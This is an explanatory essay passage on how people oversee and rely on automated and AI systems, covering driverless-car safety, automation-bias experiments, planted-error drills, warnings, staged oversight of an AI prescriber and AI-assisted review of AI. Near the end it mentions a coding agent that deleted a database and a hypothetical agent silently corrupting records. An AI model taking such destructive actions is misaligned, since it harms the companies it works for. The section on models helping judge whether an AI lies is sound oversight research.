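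Chance is unlikely to explain Waymo's result for injuries. If comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had about 1,080 over that distance, and Waymo about 194. Chance could easily change Waymo's count by 14% in either direction, but not by much more. The comparison with human drivers is less reliable because it comes from a company with an interest in the answer, but the estimate of human crashes would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate all of Waymo's advantage.

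Harkey's caution is justified about deaths, and about companies that have driven far less than Waymo. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Driving that far without a death would barely meet Kalra and Paddock's simplest test, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. A simple count includes that death, though it is little evidence of how well Waymo's cars drive.

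A passenger can decide whether to take a driverless taxi before its fatality risk is well established. Suppose they fear that it is twice as likely to kill them as an average car, whose risk is roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. On a five-mile trip, the extra risk is about one in 18 million. At $10 million per death, avoiding that risk is worth about 55 cents. Paying $5 more for a human driver would therefore be excessive caution even on this pessimistic assumption, and the injury record suggests that the human driver is the more dangerous choice. Passengers have more reason to take the taxi if they would otherwise drive home exhausted, and less if they could easily take a train, because trains are very safe.

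The passenger shouldn't apply this conclusion to every road. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Good results on city streets are weak evidence about how the cars handle closures at high speed.

A city deciding whether to allow a fleet has more at stake than 55 cents. Half a million weekly rides averaging five miles would total 130 million miles a year. Average human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over that distance. That scale justifies requiring full crash reports and independent analysis. But banning the cars until the data are complete would hinder collecting them, because the data come from driving.

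## What helps people rely on such systems to the right degree?

Telling people to pay more attention seldom helps much when they check an AI system's work all day and nearly all of it is correct. An employer can instead show them more failures in training or at work, ask them to form their own judgement first, tell them how often the AI errs, or give them another AI as an assistant. It can also arrange the work so that a missed failure does less harm. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but nearly always on failures far more common than one in 10,000.

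### Staging failures in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check an automated aid more closely after seeing it fail. In the study, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair, all of which students could verify by opening the instrument readings. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had caught.

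In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the miss before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. The students who had experienced missed faults had also opened more readings while all seemed well, about 19 a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well. The students who had only been warned had apparently learned the same lesson from the first miss, so the training's advantage was that people learned it before a failure could do harm.

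The training helped only with the kind of failure it had included. For the last fault in the test, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, at about the same rate in both groups. A fifth of those who did had opened every reading needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Participants then verified diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not seem to look any harder when the aid reported nothing wrong.

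Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each of a system's main functions. This is sensible, but trainers can only stage failures they have thought of. A pharmacist who practises on an AI system's wrong answers about blood thinners may be no better prepared for a wrong answer about an obscure antibiotic.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The drop from 80% to 18% suggests that this conclusion is too pessimistic about missed alarms, though the wrong repairs are consistent with it. The students also took the test on the same day as the training, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the benefit of seeing a failure seemed to disappear after a single correct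 task, so people may need to repeat such training often.

### Planting errors in everyday work

Airports give security officers repeated practice at finding threats during their normal work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to some of the bags that officers inspect. Many countries require it. Officers regularly see threats that would otherwise almost never appear, and airports can identify officers who miss too many. However, some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the software less effective. An officer could, for example, score well by learning to spot flaws in the fake images without getting better at finding real weapons.

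Planting errors can also help users of AI estimate the detection probability, which they rarely know. Suppose a clinic wants to know what share of the medicines assistant's errors its pharmacist catches. The assistant would make only about 50 real errors in 500,000 answers, and the clinic might never hear of the ones the pharmacist missed. If the clinic instead planted 50 wrong answers and the pharmacist caught 40, it could be 95% confident that the pharmacist catches between about 67% and 89% of errors like these. Other kinds of error could be much harder to catch.

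Hunter and colleagues propose "reliance drills" on the same principle. An organisation secretly makes an AI system give bad advice, for example by instructing a chatbot to argue for a wrong diagnosis, and checks whether the user rejects it. Many companies already test staff in a similar way with fake scam emails. Under the proposal, someone who failed a drill would first get a warning, then a training course if they kept failing. If many people failed, the organisation might redesign the decision or stop using the AI.

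Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that a drill could cause real harm or make staff anxious. It could also lead people to reject good advice or switch to chatbots that their employer doesn't monitor. In nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't measure whether drills work.

Planted errors could harm patients. If the clinic planted an error in one answer in 1,000 and the pharmacist caught 90% of them, one answer in 10,000 would contain a planted error that the pharmacist had approved, which is as often as the assistant makes errors by itself. The clinic would therefore need software that reliably stopped planted errors before they reached patients. About ten in every 11 errors in the answers the pharmacist checked would be planted, so the pharmacist might mistake a real error for a drill and not follow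 it up.

### Changing how common failures seem

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a gentler version on people who label images for training AI. The 290 participants used DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by classifying medical images. They had to identify blasts, the cancerous cells in this task, among images of white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, which participants saw after responding. Participants got no feedback on the other images, of which blasts always made up 20%. The researchers varied only the share of blasts among the feedback images, which was 20% for some participants and 50% for others.

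When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, participants missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy cells. When blasts made up half of the feedback images, participants missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms.

Epping and colleagues present this as a way to counter a cognitive bias, but participants may have been responding sensibly to the prizes, which depended only on the feedback images. If misses and false alarms count equally, the best criterion β is 4 when a fifth of the scored images show a blast and 1 when half do. Participants who saw more blasts in the feedback therefore had good reason to report one on weaker evidence. Either way, an employer can influence reviewers' judgments by choosing which cases to score. The extra false alarms are worth accepting only if misses do much more harm.

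Asking more people doesn't always help. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which one image in ten showed a blast and individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts. Majority voting raised the miss rate, and adding voters raised it further. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about an image, and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is even more likely to be wrong.

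The researchers had more success by asking for probabilities and correcting them afterwards. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, a majority vote among nine participants who answered yes or no missed 28% of the blasts. Other participants estimated the probability that each image showed a blast. The researchers corrected each person's estimates, averaged nine of them for each image and corrected the average. The result missed only about 9% of the blasts, with false alarms on about 3% of the healthy cells. The correction has the form

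ln[q/(1 − q)] = a × ln[r/(1 − r)] + b,

where r is the original probability and q is the corrected one. The researchers chose a and b to fit the images with known answers. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average estimate between 29% and 43% actually showed blasts, so the correction moved many of these averages above 50%.

This method doesn't require anyone to be more vigilant, which makes it attractive for rare failures. But it needs enough known failures to fit the correction. With one error in 10,000 answers, most of those failures would have to be planted, and the correction might not apply to other kinds of error.

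### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an AI's answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs. People either made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, had to wait for it, or chose whether and when to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. A company that depends on satisfied customers therefore has a reason not to use the most effective designs.

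The approach is less reliable when people write with AI. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 34 people to produce answers for a customer-support chatbot, using reference documents and AI drafts that sometimes contained invented facts. Having people read first, highlight text or formulate their own answer improved the results overall but didn't reliably offset the damage from the invented facts. People often added the AI's text to a correct answer they had already written, even when the two conflicted, which isn't possible when someone has to choose between two diagnoses.

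In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar tested whether people miss fewer rare cancers if they search a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks. Students either saw the computer's boxes with the image from the start, or searched and answered first, then saw the boxes and answered again. They searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition, and a tenth of the images contained a cancer. Of every 100 cancers, the computer drew a box around 60, marked the wrong place for 20 and marked nothing for the other 20. Students missed 21% of cancers when they searched first and 29% when the boxes were there from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms.

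However, when the box was in the right place, searching first raised misses from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that students who had already decided there was no cancer may have been more willing to dismiss a correct box.

That harm could outweigh the benefit with a better aid. Suppose an aid correctly marks 95 of 100 cancers. If searching first raised misses among those 95 by five percentage points, readers would miss nearly five more cancers. The aid fails on only five, so finding all of them would barely make up for the extra misses. Trained radiologists may not dismiss correct boxes as readily as students did, and Kunar suggests that clinics could refer some cases to another reader. But the improvement from 29% to 21% came with an aid that failed on 40% of cancers, so it is weak evidence for searching first with an aid that nearly always works.

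In another of Kunar's experiments, students searched first and then chose whether to see the boxes. They asked to see them on only 34% of images. They raised fewer false alarms than when the boxes appeared automatically (17% against 30%) but missed more cancers (32% against 26%).

Forming a judgement before seeing the system's answer also does little to help people who have no basis for one, such as most patients who ask whether two drugs interact.

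### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

A warning takes little effort to add and doesn't slow anyone down. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants diagnosed an imaginary disease by deciding whether each tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave a recommendation on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60–40 mixture of colours. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten.

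| Experiment | What participants were told | AI help? | Errors where the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | Yes | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | Yes | 20% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | Yes | 13% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | Yes | about 30% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | Yes | 17% |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | Yes | 35% |
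| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | Yes | 32% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | No | 4% |

In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message clearly reduced errors compared with no information, but only in the second half of the assisted task. The equivalent "80% correct" message made no clear difference. The general warning worked in the second experiment but had no detectable effect on assisted decisions in the third.

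The third experiment also shows that people who are warned about an AI can still do worse than people with no AI. Over all 60 samples, participants with AI help misclassified about 6%, whether or not they had seen the warning, while those without AI help misclassified about 3%. After the researchers switched the AI off, participants who had not seen the warning still made clearly more errors on the critical samples than people who had never had its help. Participants who had seen the warning did not, so the warning may have stopped them from picking up the AI's mistake as a habit.

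Participants in the third experiment who noticed errors estimated that about 20% of the recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17%, but they still followed many of the wrong ones.

The task in Peters and Scharlau's experiments was so easy that participants hardly needed help, and nobody should use an AI that doubles their error rate. The decision is harder for people who do need an assistant. "One answer in 10,000 is wrong" sounds reassuring even when the error can kill, and Peters and Scharlau found no overall benefit from telling people to be sceptical in general. A warning about particular drugs could be more useful to a patient, but the experiments didn't test warnings that specific.

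### Giving the reviewer an AI assistant

AI developers hope AI can help people supervise other AIs. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Some people worked alone, some saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason, and others worked through subtasks prepared by Google's Gemini. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people.

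| | Overall accuracy without assistance | Overall accuracy with assistance | Accuracy where the model was wrong, without assistance | Accuracy where the model was wrong, with assistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Where the model was right, people did better by 7.3 percentage points with the suggested answers and by 11.5 with the subtasks, and these gains kept overall accuracy nearly unchanged. But a supervisor's main job is to catch the model's errors, and people with the suggested answers missed 79% of them, compared with 63% for people working alone. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the difference.

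The suggested answers were meant to help people notice when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong, and the researchers shuffled them and hid the ranking. Yet when the top-ranked answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying and 16% in a set about values. With the subtasks, people mostly reviewed answers the model had filled in. Both kinds of assistance made people worse at recognising unsafe plans (81.2% and 84.9%, down from 89.7%) but better at recognising safe ones.

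An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern after showing people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which the AI was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's alone. They improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right but showed no significant gain where it was wrong.

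Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI might not solve this. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. If each reviewer is wrong 35% of the time, then at these correlations a second model would also be wrong on about 74% of the first model's errors, and people would be wrong on about 62%.

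People and models make different mistakes, so combining their answers could help in principle. Always choosing the right answer when either people or Sonnet had it would have raised accuracy to 78%, from 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But it is hard to know which to believe. Across 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures, the best rule for choosing between people and the model in each case was still, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than relying on people or the model alone, whichever was better.

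Shi and colleagues see more promise in assistance that provides evidence without a verdict. They cite work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence but not its own conclusion. This gives reviewers material to check without an answer they could copy.

### Relaxing oversight in stages

Regulators can start with close supervision and relax it as a system proves reliable. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends out prescriptions without prior review, and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician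 reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

The early stages would probably expose common faults while few patients were at risk. They can't rule out rare ones. By the rule of three, if the reviews of all 500 patients found no serious error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors would be

3/500 = 0.6%,

or one patient in 167. An AI that made a serious error with one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of getting through all 500 without one. The bound also assumes that the physicians catch every error. If they caught 80%, it would rise to 0.75%.

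Later sampling adds evidence slowly. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, physicians would have to review about 30,000 cases without finding an error. If they checked a tenth of all cases, the AI would have to treat around 300,000 patients to reach that number.

Testing before launch can help. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes a Nolla adviser who said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. If those cases resembled real patients and the AI made no serious errors in them, the upper bound on its serious error rate would be about 0.03%.

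The Utah acne pilot's strict limits do more to make it safe than the 500 reviews. The AI can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes oral drugs, severe acne and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Nolla must also report any harm to patients within 24 hours.

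Suppose a wrong acne prescription costs a patient $200 on average. At a failure rate of 0.6%, the expected loss is $1.20 per patient, so even a perfect review would be worth no more than that. At the same rate, the medicines assistant's errors would cost an average of $600 per answer. It is therefore reasonable to relax oversight of acne creams after a clean record with 500 patients, but not oversight of blood thinners. According to KSL, Nolla is also exploring birth control, and some contraceptives raise the risk of blood clots. Regulators would need much more evidence than the same schedule could provide before allowing birth control prescriptions.

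### Limiting harm without relying on vigilance

Hard limits work even when nobody is paying attention. The developer of the medicines assistant could program it never to declare blood thinners and other dangerous drugs safe, and to refer patients who ask about them to a pharmacist. Patients would be nearly as safe as if they phoned the pharmacist about every question, without having to know which drugs are dangerous.

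But some patients would lose out. Someone with an urgent question at midnight would get no answer, and might ask a chatbot with fewer safeguards instead. Users might also assume that any drug the software doesn't block is safe, much as Patterson and Kunar's participants missed more cancers when the aid had not flagged them. In Utah, patients outside the limits have to see a clinician, and HealthDay puts a typical dermatologist visit at $150 to $300, compared with about $5 a month for the app.

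Automatic emergency braking also acts when the driver does not. Nissan Rogues with automatic braking and crash warnings had far fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without them. This evidence is stronger than any for reminders to watch the road. But automatic braking has limits too, as the BlueCruise crashes showed.

Making actions reversible lets people correct a failure they didn't prevent. If Grigorev's coding agent could only have scheduled the database's deletion for a week later, or had lacked access to the backups, its mistake would have been a nuisance. Such safeguards require extra storage and a wait whenever someone intends to delete something. They also can't undo some harms, such as a fatal drug interaction, and they work only if somebody notices the failure in time. Thirty days of backups will not help a company that discovers after six months that an agent has been corrupting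 its records.

Independent checks can catch silent failures, but they take a lot of time when people do them. Double reading of mammograms takes readers twice as long, and Kunar doubts that Britain can sustain this as more women need screening. Software can do some checks with less human work. The medicines assistant could look up every pair of drugs in an interaction database and withhold its answer whenever the two differed. If the database erred once in a million times and its errors were unrelated to the assistant's, both would be wrong once in 10 billion times. But both might have the same gaps, especially about new drugs. Most decisions would also depend on the database, and the assistant could safely answer only the questions the database covers.
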